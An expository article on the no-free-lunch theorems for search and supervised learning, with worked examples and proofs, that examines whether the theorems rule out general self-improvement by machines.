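# No-free-lunch theorems and the argument against general self-improvement

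## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about search and learning, most of them from the 1990s. A no-free-lunch theorem is a result that all methods of a given kind perform equally when one averages over a stated set or distribution of problems. In the best-known versions the average runs over every possible problem and gives each the same weight, and a carefully designed method then does no better than random guessing. Some writers have concluded that there can be no general intelligence, and so no machine that keeps making itself more generally capable. In its simplest form the argument runs:

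1. Averaged over all problems, no method does better than chance.
2. General ability is average performance over all problems.
3. The point of self-improvement is to raise general ability.
4. Therefore general self-improvement is impossible.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If every method has the same average score, and general ability means that average, then replacing one method with a supposedly better one does not change general ability. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise or show that a word changes its meaning between steps. Premise 1 is a mathematical result, provided that "averaged" means every problem counts equally. Premise 2 is a choice of definition. Premise 3 describes what the builders of self-improving systems hope for.

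### Problems, methods, priors and biases

Someone turning the dial of an old radio to find the clearest signal is solving a search problem. Each dial position is a candidate solution, and the objective function is the rule that gives each position its clarity. Each objective function is a separate problem, so a town with different transmitters is a different problem. A method is a rule for choosing the next position, given the positions already tried and how each sounded. "Keep turning the same way while the sound improves" is a method, and so is trying new positions at random. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) similarly define a search method as a mapping from the points already visited to one new point. They judge it by the scores it has found after a given number of distinct tries, not by clock time. Their theorem therefore does not cover ordinary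 improvements in speed, such as a computer running the same search twice as fast.

Learning from examples has the same parts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine a person who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from the earlier mornings alone, whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories, from three tasty bowls to three bad ones, and each history is a problem. A method specifies what to guess on the first morning, after one tasty bowl or one bad one, and after each of the four possible two-day records. That makes seven guesses with two options each, so there are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 methods. Many are silly. One always guesses "tasty", and another expects a bad bowl exactly when the last one was tasty.

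"Method" here includes procedures for choosing or changing algorithms. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes a scientist who tries several favourite algorithms on the data and uses the one that tests best to make the final prediction. This whole procedure is still a single rule from data to predictions, so the theorems apply to it too. The same is true of a program that rewrites its own code in response to data, if the starting code and the data together determine everything it does. A defender of the argument can therefore apply premise 1 to the whole course of a system's self-improvement as well as to the system at any one moment.

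A prior over problems assigns each possible problem a probability of being the one faced. The uniform prior makes them all equally likely, so each oatmeal history has probability 1/8. Suppose the first two bowls were tasty. Under the uniform prior, the third is still equally likely to be tasty or bad, so the eater has learned nothing about it. Now suppose the cook buys oats by the sack, so that quality comes in runs, and three tasty bowls are three times as likely as two tasty bowls followed by a bad one. After two tasty bowls, the chance of a third is then 3/4. Such a prior is a structured distribution, in which some patterns are likelier than others, so seen cases carry information about unseen ones. Real radios are structured in the same sense, since neighbouring dial positions tend to sound alike.

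People rarely write down such a prior. Wolpert and Macready give the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A practitioner may know every distance on the map and still run the same algorithm as on any other map. The practitioner is then treating one fully specified problem as a draw from a class of problems.

Inductive bias is a neutral term for whatever makes a learner prefer one prediction about unseen cases over another that fits the data equally well. After two tasty bowls, the record is equally consistent with the next bowl being tasty or bad, so the eater needs some other basis for predicting one or the other. An eater who always guesses "tasty" also has an inductive bias. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the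 observed instances. Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden this definition in their survey of how learning systems select biases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the sound lesson of the theorems to be that any procedure whose only input is data must have a bias, which determines where it does well and where it fails.

Bias and prior are easy to run together, because statisticians often build a bias into a method by giving it a prior of its own. In what follows, the prior over problems belongs to the situation and the bias belongs to the method. Wolpert shows how they combine. To get a method's expected score, take its score on each possible problem, multiply by the probability of that problem, and add up:

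expected score = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(f) × (score of the method on f)

Here f ranges over all problems, and P(f) is the prior probability of f. A method does well to the extent that it scores highly on the probable problems, which Wolpert calls being "aligned" with P(f).

### One task, many tasks, all tasks

In general self-improvement, a system repeatedly changes itself in ways that raise its performance across a wide range of problems, including ones it has not met. A student who learns to take better notes improves in many courses, including ones not yet chosen, whereas a chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself improves at one task. Improving at all possible tasks is a much stranger idea, because most possible tasks have no pattern to find, and some have patterns that make the habits that work elsewhere counterproductive.

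The oatmeal example is small enough to show all three by counting. Two methods both guess "tasty" on the first morning. After that, one ("repeat") predicts whatever happened the day before, and the other ("switch") predicts the opposite.

| Histories counted | Wrong guesses by "repeat" | Wrong guesses by "switch" |
|---|---|---|
| One: three tasty bowls | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Many: the six in which the taste changes at most once | 7 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
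| All eight | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

The middle row leaves out the two histories in which good and bad bowls alternate. Across those two, "repeat" gets five of its six guesses wrong and "switch" gets only one wrong, which exactly cancels the earlier lead of "repeat". An eater who gives up "switch" for "repeat" therefore improves at one history and across a majority of them, but gains nothing on the equal-weight average of all eight. The definition of general self-improvement concerns the middle row, but Premise 2 replaces it with the bottom row.

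Writers on the theorems differ over which set of problems matters. Webb (1996), in *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance*, accepts that no bias can win across all possible learning tasks, but treats real-world tasks as a distinctive subset on which one might. By contrast, Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, their introduction to a reprint of the 1997 paper, argue that a researcher who shows that a new algorithm wins on a set of test problems has also proved that it must do worse on average over all the problems outside the set. This is true if the average counts every outside problem equally, but it is misleading as a forecast about the next problem a user will bring.

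*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey by von Luxburg and Schölkopf, illustrates premise 2 by drawing the performance of each classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) as a curve over all possible situations. The area under the curve represents the classifier's average performance, and it is the same for every classifier, including a general-purpose one. On this picture, a method's competence can be broad or narrow, but no method has more competence in total.

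Two algorithms with the same average performance can still perform differently on individual problems, and one can do better on more of them. According to a research brief from the Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert works, one algorithm can be slightly better than another in most circumstances but far worse in the rest. Premise 1 therefore rules out being better on average over all possible tasks, but not being better at most of them.

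### From Hume to the 1990s

The worry behind the theorems goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who set it out in 1739 in *A Treatise of Human Nature* and more briefly in 1748. Hume asked what reasoning leads people from the fact that bread has nourished them so far to the expectation that the next loaf will too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his answer as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot justify the expectation, since there is no contradiction in a loaf that looks the same but fails to nourish. Experience cannot justify it either, since any argument from experience already assumes that the unobserved will resemble the observed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald match the theorems to the first half of the dilemma. For any learning method there are logically possible situations in which it does badly, so no proof from logic alone can justify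 the method. The second half is a philosophical argument that no theorem about averages establishes. Sewell's website *No Free Lunch Theorems* therefore goes too far in claiming that Wolpert's result "calls the whole of science into question", because that conclusion also requires the second half of Hume's dilemma.

Wolpert published an early version of the results in 1992. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) restated them as a principle that good performance in some learning situations comes with an equal amount of bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996) gave the full treatment in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showing that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" possible targets on which the first has the lower expected error as targets on which the second does. He measured off-training-set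 error, which counts only cases absent from the training data, so memorizing that data doesn't reduce it. Wolpert credited the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist D. Haussler. In 1997, Wolpert and Macready extended the idea to search in a paper that had more than 10,000 citations by the summer of 2020.

### Two questions that decide the matter

Premise 1 depends on averaging over problems with equal weights, or with other weights that have enough of the same symmetry. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted that Schaffer's law was true but objected that it sums performance without regard to how probable each target is. They argued that such a sum is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that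 the theorems assume such a universe. He uses the uniform average to compare algorithms, and adds that merely observing that the real world is not uniform gives no reason to choose one algorithm over another. For self-improvement, the issue is whether "general ability" should mean average performance with every conceivable problem counted equally, or with problems weighted by how likely a system is to meet them.

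The argument also assumes that the distribution of problems is set in advance and that the learner cannot affect it. In the formula for the expected score, the probability of a problem, P(f), does not depend on the method. Wolpert makes this step explicit in his derivation, where he replaces the probability of a problem given the algorithm with the plain probability of the problem. This fixed-distribution assumption suits a learner that can only choose its method, but it applies less clearly to one that can also change the problems it faces.

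Wolpert and Macready proved a second theorem, for objective functions that change during the search. They required each change to be one-to-one, so that no two problems turn into the same problem. Without that condition, they explained, the changes could lead to a limited set of problems on which some algorithms do better than others. They left that case to future work.

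## The theorem for search and optimization

For search problems, premise 1 rests on a theorem that can be proved in a few lines of counting. Wolpert and Macready first proved it in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, a 1995 technical report, but later writers usually cite it as Theorem 1 of their 1997 paper. Christian Igel, in his review chapter *No Free Lunch Theorems*, credits Rawlins with stating the basic result in 1991, though without a rigorous proof.

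### The model

Let X be the set of candidate solutions and Y the set of possible scores, both finite, with sizes |X| and |Y|. An objective function f assigns one score to each candidate, so there are |Y|<sup>|X|</sup> possible objective functions. For a radio with three dial positions, each scored 0 for noise or 1 for a clear signal, there are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8.

Wolpert and Macready see no practical loss in requiring finite sets, because a digital computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits, typically 32 or 64. The requirement matters more in pure mathematics. In *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (2014), Alabert, Caballero and colleagues studied random functions on the real numbers between 0 and 1. They found that, under mild technical conditions, all methods tie only when the function is essentially constant, so there is nothing to search for.

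A search consists of queries. Each query picks a candidate and returns its score, and after m queries the record is the ordered list (x<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>), …, (x<sub>m</sub>, y<sub>m</sub>). A search method, or algorithm, is a rule that maps every record, including the empty one, to a candidate not yet in it. Hill climbing fits this definition, and so do evolutionary algorithms, which breed new candidates from good earlier ones. Every candidate scored counts as a query, so a hill climber that checks six neighbours before moving to the best of them has made six queries, and all six scores go into the record.

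Performance can be any function of the scores y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>m</sub>, such as the highest score so far or the number of queries before some score passes a threshold. It cannot depend on which candidates produced the scores.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 compares any two algorithms, a and b, after the same number of queries m. For every possible sequence of scores y = (y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>m</sub>),

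Σ<sub>f</sub> P(y | f, m, a) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(y | f, m, b)

Here P(y | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a, run for m queries on f, gets exactly the scores in y, in order. If a makes no random choices, this probability is 0 or 1, so the sum counts the functions on which a produces y. In Alabert and colleagues' version, the number of functions on which a produces y equals the number on which b does.

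The proof finds that number by fixing a deterministic algorithm a and any sequence of m scores, then determining which functions make the algorithm produce that sequence.

1. The record starts out empty, so a always begins with the same candidate, x<sub>1</sub>. The function must have f(x<sub>1</sub>) = y<sub>1</sub>.
2. The record is now (x<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>), whatever the rest of f looks like. The algorithm therefore goes on to one particular new candidate, x<sub>2</sub>, and the function must have f(x<sub>2</sub>) = y<sub>2</sub>.
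3. Continuing in this way up to query m gives m different candidates. The function produces the chosen sequence exactly when it has the right score at each of them.
4. The other |X| − m candidates can have any scores at all, with |Y| options each. So exactly |Y|<sup>|X|−m</sup> functions produce the sequence.

Algorithm b may visit different candidates, but its run also involves m conditions at m different points, so its count is the same. Step 3 depends on the ban on repeated queries, because if x<sub>2</sub> could equal x<sub>1</sub>, the second condition would either repeat the first or contradict it.

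It follows that the average performance over all problems has a formula in which the algorithm does not appear. If c(y) is the performance that goes with the score sequence y, the average is

(1 / |Y|<sup>m</sup>) × Σ<sub>y</sub> c(y)

where the sum runs over all sequences of m scores. Any two algorithms without random choices also have the same spread of results, since each produces every sequence equally often.

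The original proof reaches the same result by induction. Wolpert and Macready showed that each further query divides the number of compatible functions by |Y|, whichever point the algorithm queries. Köppen later raised technical points about the proof, and Köppen, Wolpert and Macready (2001) published a simpler one.

Suppose there are 100 possible scores. By the formula, m queries miss the top score with probability (99/100)<sup>m</sup> on average over all problems, so 459 queries find it on about 99% of problems. This holds whether there are a thousand candidates or a billion, because a typical function from the full set has top scores scattered throughout. Blind search is quite good at finding high scores on such functions, and by the theorem no other method is better. Wolpert and Macready propose averages of this kind as a benchmark. If an algorithm's best score so far improves no faster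 than the formula predicts, there is little reason to call the algorithm well suited to its problem.

### All eight functions on three points

The three-position radio is small enough to check by hand. One algorithm always queries position 1 and then position 2. An adaptive algorithm queries position 1 first, then the neighbouring position 2 if the signal was clear or position 3 if it was noise.

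| Scores at positions 1, 2, 3 | Fixed order obtains | Adaptive rule obtains |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In each of the two right-hand columns, every sequence of two scores occurs twice, as the formula 2<sup>3−2</sup> = 2 requires. Both algorithms find a clear signal on six of the eight functions. Only the adaptive rule succeeds on the function where position 3 alone is clear, and only the fixed order succeeds on the one where position 2 alone is clear. On the other six functions, they either both succeed or both fail.

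Twelve rules are possible for two queries here (three first positions, then two choices after a 0 and two after a 1), and each succeeds on six functions. That includes the opposite of the adaptive rule, which stays close after noise and jumps away from a clear signal. Wolpert and Macready make the same point about hill climbing, which does no better than hill descending over all functions, even when the goal is a maximum.

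One algorithm can beat another on more functions than it loses on, even when their averages are equal. Radcliffe and Surry (1995), in *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms*, took the same eight functions and counted the queries needed to reach the lowest score, using three fixed orders, A (1, 2, 3), B (2, 3, 1) and C (3, 1, 2). Each order needs one query on five of the functions, two queries on two of them and three on the last, for an average of 1.5. But B is faster than A on three functions and slower on only two. C has the same advantage over B, and A has it over C. A system that kept replacing its search order with one that wins on more functions could therefore go from A to B to C and back to A.

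The wins can also differ in size. A beats B by two queries on one function, while B never beats A by more than one. Wolpert and Macready had shown with their own example that such lopsided pairs exist, but they did not know how common they are. The theorem leaves a choice between rare large wins and frequent small ones, which may matter to someone who fears the worst case.

The same result holds in a slightly larger case. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) tested all 24 fixed orders of querying four points on all 16 functions that assign each point a 0 or 1. Sroka scored each order by how early it reached a 0, from 1 (at the first query) to 0 (at the last), and all the orders had the same mean score. The enumeration leaves out adaptive rules, which the counting proof covers.

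### The fit between an algorithm and a prior

When problems are not all equally likely, the expected score is the weighted sum given earlier. The same weighting yields the probability of each sequence of scores:

P(y | m, a) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(y | f, m, a) × P(f)

The right-hand side is an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The first list describes the algorithm and the second is the prior over problems. In the radio example, write 1 for each function on which an algorithm finds a clear signal and 0 for each on which it fails. In the order of the table, the lists are

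- fixed order: (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)
- adaptive rule: (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

The uniform prior is a list with 1/8 in every place. Its inner product with an algorithm's list depends only on how many 1s that list contains, and by Theorem 1 the list for each of the twelve rules contains six.

Wolpert and Macready interpret this geometrically, treating each list as a vector, here in eight dimensions. The uniform prior points along the diagonal. All twelve vectors contain six 1s and two 0s, so they have the same length and lie on a cone around the diagonal, each at exactly 30 degrees to it. A prior that points in another direction may be closer to some vectors than to others, and the algorithm with the closest vector does best under that prior.

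For the two algorithms in the table, the comparison comes down to a single subtraction:

adaptive success − fixed success = P(0, 0, 1) − P(0, 1, 0)

The adaptive rule is better if a lone clear signal is more likely at position 3 than at position 2, and worse if it is less likely there. The probabilities of the other six functions don't affect the comparison. So these two algorithms can tie even when the prior is far from uniform.

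In principle, a fully known prior determines a best algorithm. Igel shows how to compute it by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last query and finds the best choice for every possible record. The number of possible records grows so quickly that the computation is usually infeasible. Wolpert and Macready note that in most applications it is hard even to write down a plausible prior P(f).

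### What the model leaves out

The model ignores computing time, so the theorem does not cover ordinary gains in speed. But the model also allows a program unlimited computation between queries, and even that brings no advantage. Igel points out that it makes no difference whether an algorithm goes through the candidates in order or runs a complex internal simulation before each choice. In most of the applications Igel had worked on, evaluating candidates took far longer than choosing them, so counting only queries was a fair approximation.

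The theorem also leaves out repeated queries, and an algorithm can improve its average performance over all problems by avoiding them. A program that queries position 1 of the radio twice finds a clear signal on four of the eight functions. If it instead keeps a list of the positions it has tried and skips them, it succeeds on six. Wolpert and Macready treat revisits as a distortion in the measurement and compare "compacted" algorithms, with the repeats removed. But most practical search programs do revisit candidates, partly because checking every new candidate against a long record takes time and memory. Radcliffe and Surry conclude that a change that reduces revisiting could help across the entire set of problems, though it would require more computation. This is a general gain for a self-improving system, but it ends once the system stops repeating queries.

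The theorem also assumes that querying is the only way to learn about f. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, which discards whole families of candidates based on a partial solution. In the travelling salesman problem, if the first five legs of a route are together longer than the best complete tour found so far, a program can reject every tour that begins with those legs without measuring those tours in full. A program that can read a formula for f may need even fewer queries, since it can, for example, calculate the highest point of a simple parabola from its coefficients.

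A later preface to English (1996), in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, points out that Theorem 1 also assumes all the algorithms under comparison use their scores in the same way. If one program reports the best candidate in its record and another reports the last, the first will do better over all problems, even if both made identical queries. Theorem 1 compares only ways of choosing queries, so it does not cover improvements in handling the results.

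### Why random choices make no difference

The result also holds for randomized algorithms, although the proof dealt only with deterministic ones, which always do the same thing after the same record. A program can draw all its random numbers before the first query and store them, and from then on it follows one deterministic rule. As Igel explains, a randomized algorithm is therefore a random choice among deterministic ones. Its average over all problems is a weighted average of their averages, which are equal by Theorem 1.

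If a coin toss decides between the fixed order and the adaptive rule, the program succeeds with probability 1/2 on each of the two functions where they differ. It always succeeds on five others and always fails on the one with no clear signal, so on average it still succeeds on six of the eight functions.

Random choices change how success is spread over the problems, but not the average over all eight functions. A program that picks two of the three positions at random finds a lone clear signal with probability 2/3, wherever the signal is, while the fixed order always finds it in two of the positions and never in the third. Someone who suspects that an adversary chose the problem may well prefer the random program.

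### Programs that rewrite themselves

The search model makes it possible to check, step by step, the earlier claim that a self-rewriting program is still a single rule. Suppose such a program begins with code c<sub>0</sub>. After each query, the computer runs the current code on the record so far, and this produces both the next query and a new version of the code:

(next query, c<sub>i+1</sub>) = U(c<sub>i</sub>, record after i queries)

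U stands for the machine that executes the code. Only the machine has to stay the same, so the part of the code that does the rewriting may change too.

Version c<sub>1</sub> depends only on c<sub>0</sub>, because the record was still empty when the machine produced it. Version c<sub>2</sub> depends on c<sub>1</sub> and the first score, and therefore only on c<sub>0</sub> and the first score. By the same reasoning, every later version and every query depends only on c<sub>0</sub> and the record. Since c<sub>0</sub> is the same on every problem, the whole process is a single rule that maps each record to the next query, which is what the model calls an algorithm. Theorem 1 therefore covers it, provided that the program keeps making new queries rather than spending the rest of its run rewriting itself.

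The adaptive rule in the table could be such a program. Its initial code would be "query the positions in the order 1, 2, 3". If the first score is 0, the program deletes this line and writes "query position 3 next". It makes the same queries as the adaptive rule, so it also succeeds on six of the eight functions. Without the rewriting, it would follow the fixed order and still succeed on six, since the rewriting adds a success on one function and removes a success on another.

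Under a uniform prior, the gain is exactly zero at every step of the run, not just in total. After a 0 at position 1, four functions remain possible. Positions 2 and 3 are each clear in two of them, so the program has nothing to gain by changing its plan. More data would not help. If there were a thousand positions and the program had scores for 900, each of the remaining hundred would still be clear in exactly half of the functions that fit those scores. A program that used those scores to redesign itself completely would have the same chance at the next query as before.

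When the theorems appeared, English recalls, researchers commonly claimed that evolutionary optimizers gained information about a problem during the run and adapted themselves to perform better. English's original paper compares the candidates to identical roulette wheels. A gambler may use any system to move between the wheels, and may revise it after every spin, but the odds on the next wheel stay the same. The later preface overstates the point when it calls the choice of candidates statistically independent of the scores obtained, because the adaptive rule's second query depends on its first score. Under a uniform prior, the theorem requires only that the record of past evaluations does not change the odds for a candidate that has not been evaluated.

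A self-improving program might also test two versions of its search method on the problem at hand and keep the one that has done better so far. Wolpert and Macready analysed this case by holding one function fixed and averaging over all pairs of algorithms that could have produced the results so far, rather than averaging over problems. For any function, keeping the better algorithm does no better on average in the rest of the search than keeping the worse one.

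This result is less damaging to self-improvement than it sounds, because the average includes every algorithm that fits the record up to that point, and most of these go on to do something unrelated to what they did before. Two versions of a short, orderly program are not a random draw from that collection. Wolpert and Macready say that a sensible choice must take into account which algorithms are competing, and they leave open which collections of algorithms would favour keeping the winner.

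*From Performance to Understanding* (2025), a paper on the automated design of optimization algorithms, calls the idea of finding the best algorithm across all possible problems "devoid of meaning". It recommends designing for narrower classes of problems with known regularities, where one algorithm can beat another.

The proof depends on the record being the program's only source of information about f. Random numbers don't affect the proof because they have no connection with the problem. But suppose someone who knows the town tells the program where a clear station is, whenever there is one. The program then succeeds on seven of the eight functions, and the counting argument fails at its first step because the first query is no longer the same for every function.

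## The theorems for learning from examples

A search program chooses which candidates to score. In supervised learning, a program instead receives a training set of cases with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of other cases. Wolpert and Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorem for this setting, and it takes a simple form when there are two labels, such as "tasty" and "bad". If every way of labelling the cases is equally likely, then for every learner A and every training set S that leaves out at least one case,

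E<sub>f</sub>[error of A(S) on the cases outside S] = 1/2

Here f is the true labelling, A(S) is the prediction rule the learner produces from S, and E<sub>f</sub> is the average over all labellings.

### Eight kinds of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with a second oatmeal example, in which the eater relies on three yes/no features of the bowl (temperature, colour and smell) instead of on earlier mornings. There are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 kinds of bowl, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways to label them.

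Suppose the eater has tried six of the eight kinds, all except G and H, and disliked them all. Four of the 256 labellings fit this record, and under the uniform prior they are equally probable. One learner predicts that G and H are both bad, and another predicts that G is bad and H is tasty.

| True labels of G and H | Error of "both bad" | Error of "G bad, H tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 0 | 1/2 |
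| bad, tasty | 1/2 | 0 |
| tasty, bad | 1/2 | 1 |
| tasty, tasty | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each learner is entirely right under one of the four labellings of G and H, half right under two and entirely wrong under one, even though "both bad" looks like the more sensible prediction after six bad bowls. The same is true of a learner that makes either of the two remaining predictions, and it would still be true if some of the six bowls had been tasty. A learner may respond differently to each of the 64 possible records for those six kinds, but its average error on G and H is 1/2 after every one.

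*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) extends the count to any number of labels. If there are n cases and k possible labels, and the learner has seen m of the cases, then k<sup>n−m</sup> labellings fit the data. At any unseen case, each label is correct in k<sup>n−m−1</sup> of these labellings, or a share of 1/k. Every learner therefore has an expected error of 1 − 1/k on unseen cases, which is 90% with ten labels.

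Labels can also be partly random, so that the same kind of bowl is sometimes tasty and sometimes not. The result still holds if, for each kind of bowl, every probability of being tasty is equally likely. It also doesn't matter how common each kind of bowl is, because the uniform prior is only over the labels.

### Which errors count

The theorem would be false if the error included cases from the training set. Suppose all eight kinds of bowl are equally common. A learner that remembers the six labels it has seen makes no mistakes on those kinds and is wrong about G and H half the time on average, so its overall error averages (6 × 0 + 2 × 1/2) / 8 = 1/8. A learner that ignores the data and always predicts "tasty" averages 1/2. Remembering more labels therefore lowers the average error over the whole set of problems, much as avoiding repeated queries improves average performance in search.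 Wolpert leaves out the seen cases because he is interested in how well a learner generalizes beyond them.

Most of learning theory uses the overall error instead. In large problems the choice often makes little difference, because a new case is rarely one the learner has already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of 40 yes/no features, which define about a trillion possible cases. If all are equally common and the training set has fewer than a million examples, the two expected errors differ by less than about one in a million.

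The theorem also depends on the loss function, the rule that assigns a penalty to each mistake. The results above use zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert showed that other losses, such as quadratic loss, allow one learner to beat another on average over all problems. For example, if the labels are 0 and 1 and the learner can answer with any number from 0 to 1, the quadratic loss is the squared distance between the answer and the true label. Under the uniform prior, answering 1 for an unseen case gives a loss of either 0 or 1, which averages 1/2, while answering 1/2 always gives a loss of 1/4. A learner can therefore lower its average loss by answering 1/2 instead of 0 or 1 on unseen cases. If the loss is the distance itself rather than its square, every answer has an average loss of 1/2 and the theorem holds again.

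Errors that are not equally bad have a similar effect. If eating a poisonous mushroom is ten times as bad as throwing away a good one, a learner that calls every unfamiliar mushroom poisonous does better on average than one that calls them all safe. The counting argument works only if every answer has the same total loss when summed over all possible labels. But when it fails for this reason, the best answer for an unseen case is the same whatever the training data. A self-improving system can therefore make the gain once, by taking account of the loss function, and further data will not add to it.

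### A bad problem for every learner

A well-known textbook theorem does without the average over problems. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, consider any learner for two-label problems that receives m training examples, where m is less than half the number of possible cases. They prove that there is a distribution D over labelled cases with two properties:

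- Some rule f makes no errors at all under D.
- With probability at least 1/7, the learner receives a training set from which it produces a rule with an error of at least 1/8 under D.

The error here includes the seen cases. The proof goes as follows.

1. Pick 2m cases and make them equally common. There are 2<sup>2m</sup> ways to label them.
2. The learner receives m random examples, possibly with repeats, so at least m of the 2m cases remain unseen.
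3. Take any unseen case and pair off the labellings that differ only there. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction and is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, its error on that case is 1/2.
4. At least half of the cases are unseen, so the learner's overall error averages at least 1/4.
5. An average cannot exceed its largest term. Under at least one labelling, then, the expected error is 1/4 or more, and this labelling gives the bad distribution D.
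6. Let q be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. The expected error is then at most q + (1 − q)/8, and for this to reach 1/4, q must be at least 1/7.

Step 3 repeats the oatmeal count, but only to show that at least one bad labelling exists. The theorem does not depend on how probable such labellings are, so objections to the uniform prior do not affect it. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, checked the proof in Isabelle, a program that verifies every step, and proved the slightly stronger result that the error is strictly above 1/8.

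The bound rises as the training set covers less of the domain. If there are at least k times as many possible cases as examples, the learner has an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k) on at least one problem. With ten times as many cases as examples, the bound is 45%. Real training sets usually cover a tiny fraction of the possible cases, so in the worst case a learner may do little better than a coin toss.

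### The learner comes first, then the problem

The claim that every learner does badly on some problem is much weaker than the claim that a single problem is bad for every learner. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe an adversary who knows the learner and then picks the labelling f. The resulting problem is never bad for every learner, since one that always outputs f would solve it perfectly.

The distribution on which a learner fails can also depend on the number of examples. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) uses the theorem to show that, without restrictions on the rules, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution. This doesn't imply that there is a single distribution on which a learner keeps failing however many examples it gets.

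This order of choice matters for a learner that can change. Suppose version 1 of a system does badly on some problem, and the system replaces itself with version 2. The theorem implies that version 2 also does badly on some problem, but it may be a different one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on computable methods for predicting an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Under several standards of success, Belot showed that for every method there is another that succeeds wherever the first does, and in further situations as well. The lack of a universal learner is therefore compatible with unlimited improvement, although these results do not show that a system could find the better method or would ever meet the added situations.

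A defender of the argument against self-improvement can reply that a system whose rewriting depends only on the training data is still a single learner, as in search. An adversary can therefore choose a problem that defeats the whole rewriting process, not just one version of the system, provided the process receives fewer examples than half the number of possible cases. This is correct, but it shows only that such a problem exists. The problems a system actually meets need not have been chosen to exploit its weaknesses.

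### When some inputs are much commoner than others

The bad distribution in the proof makes 2m cases equally common. Real inputs are much less even, and most possible arrangements of pixels, for example, never turn up as photographs. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, ask whether a no-free-lunch theorem still holds if one limits how evenly the inputs can be spread. They measure the spread by Rényi entropy, written H<sub>α</sub>, whose exponential can be read as an effective number of inputs:

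exp(H<sub>α</sub>(Q)) = (Σ<sub>x</sub> Q(x)<sup>α</sup>)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

Q(x) is the probability of input x, and α, which here lies between 0 and 1, controls how much rare inputs count. If N inputs are equally likely, the effective number is N for every α. If instead one of the eight kinds of oatmeal turns up 90% of the time and the other seven share the rest equally, the effective number depends on α. At α = 0 it is 8, because the formula just counts the possible inputs. It falls to about 1.7 as α approaches 1.

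The new theorem applies to any number n<sub>0</sub> and any learner given at most n<sub>0</sub> examples. For each such learner, there is a labelling, and an input distribution with an effective number of at most 2n<sub>0</sub>, for which the expected error is at least 1/4. With p possible labels, the bound becomes (p − 1)/(2p), which approaches 1/2 as p grows.

The proof applies the textbook theorem to a chosen set of 2n<sub>0</sub> equally likely inputs, so the bad distribution is still uniform, but over a smaller set. The result relates the size of the training sets covered to the effective number of inputs. With 40 yes/no features, the textbook theorem covers training sets of up to about 550 billion examples. If the effective number of inputs is known to be at most 10,000, the new theorem guarantees a bad problem only for training sets of up to 5,000 examples.

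Suzuki and Wang also prove a near-converse: an amount of data roughly proportional to the effective number is enough to keep the generalization gap small. The gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. The result holds for models of any size, but only for deterministic learners that ignore the order of the examples. That excludes stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. A learner with a small gap can still have a large error, since one that always predicts "tasty" may be wrong equally often on old and new bowls. Suzuki and Wang concede that their theory can hardly explain the success of real large models, because estimating the Rényi entropy of real data would take at least as much data as learning does.

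Neither of their results restricts the labels. Uneven inputs help because many new cases repeat old ones, which a learner can answer from memory. But on cases outside the training set, the average error under the uniform prior stays at 1/2 however uneven the inputs are.

### How learning theory can still prove guarantees

Learning theorists also prove that standard methods work. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile these proofs with the no-free-lunch theorems by distinguishing two kinds of learner. A data-only learner needs only data to make predictions. A model-dependent learner also needs a model, such as a set F of candidate rules that the user considers promising.

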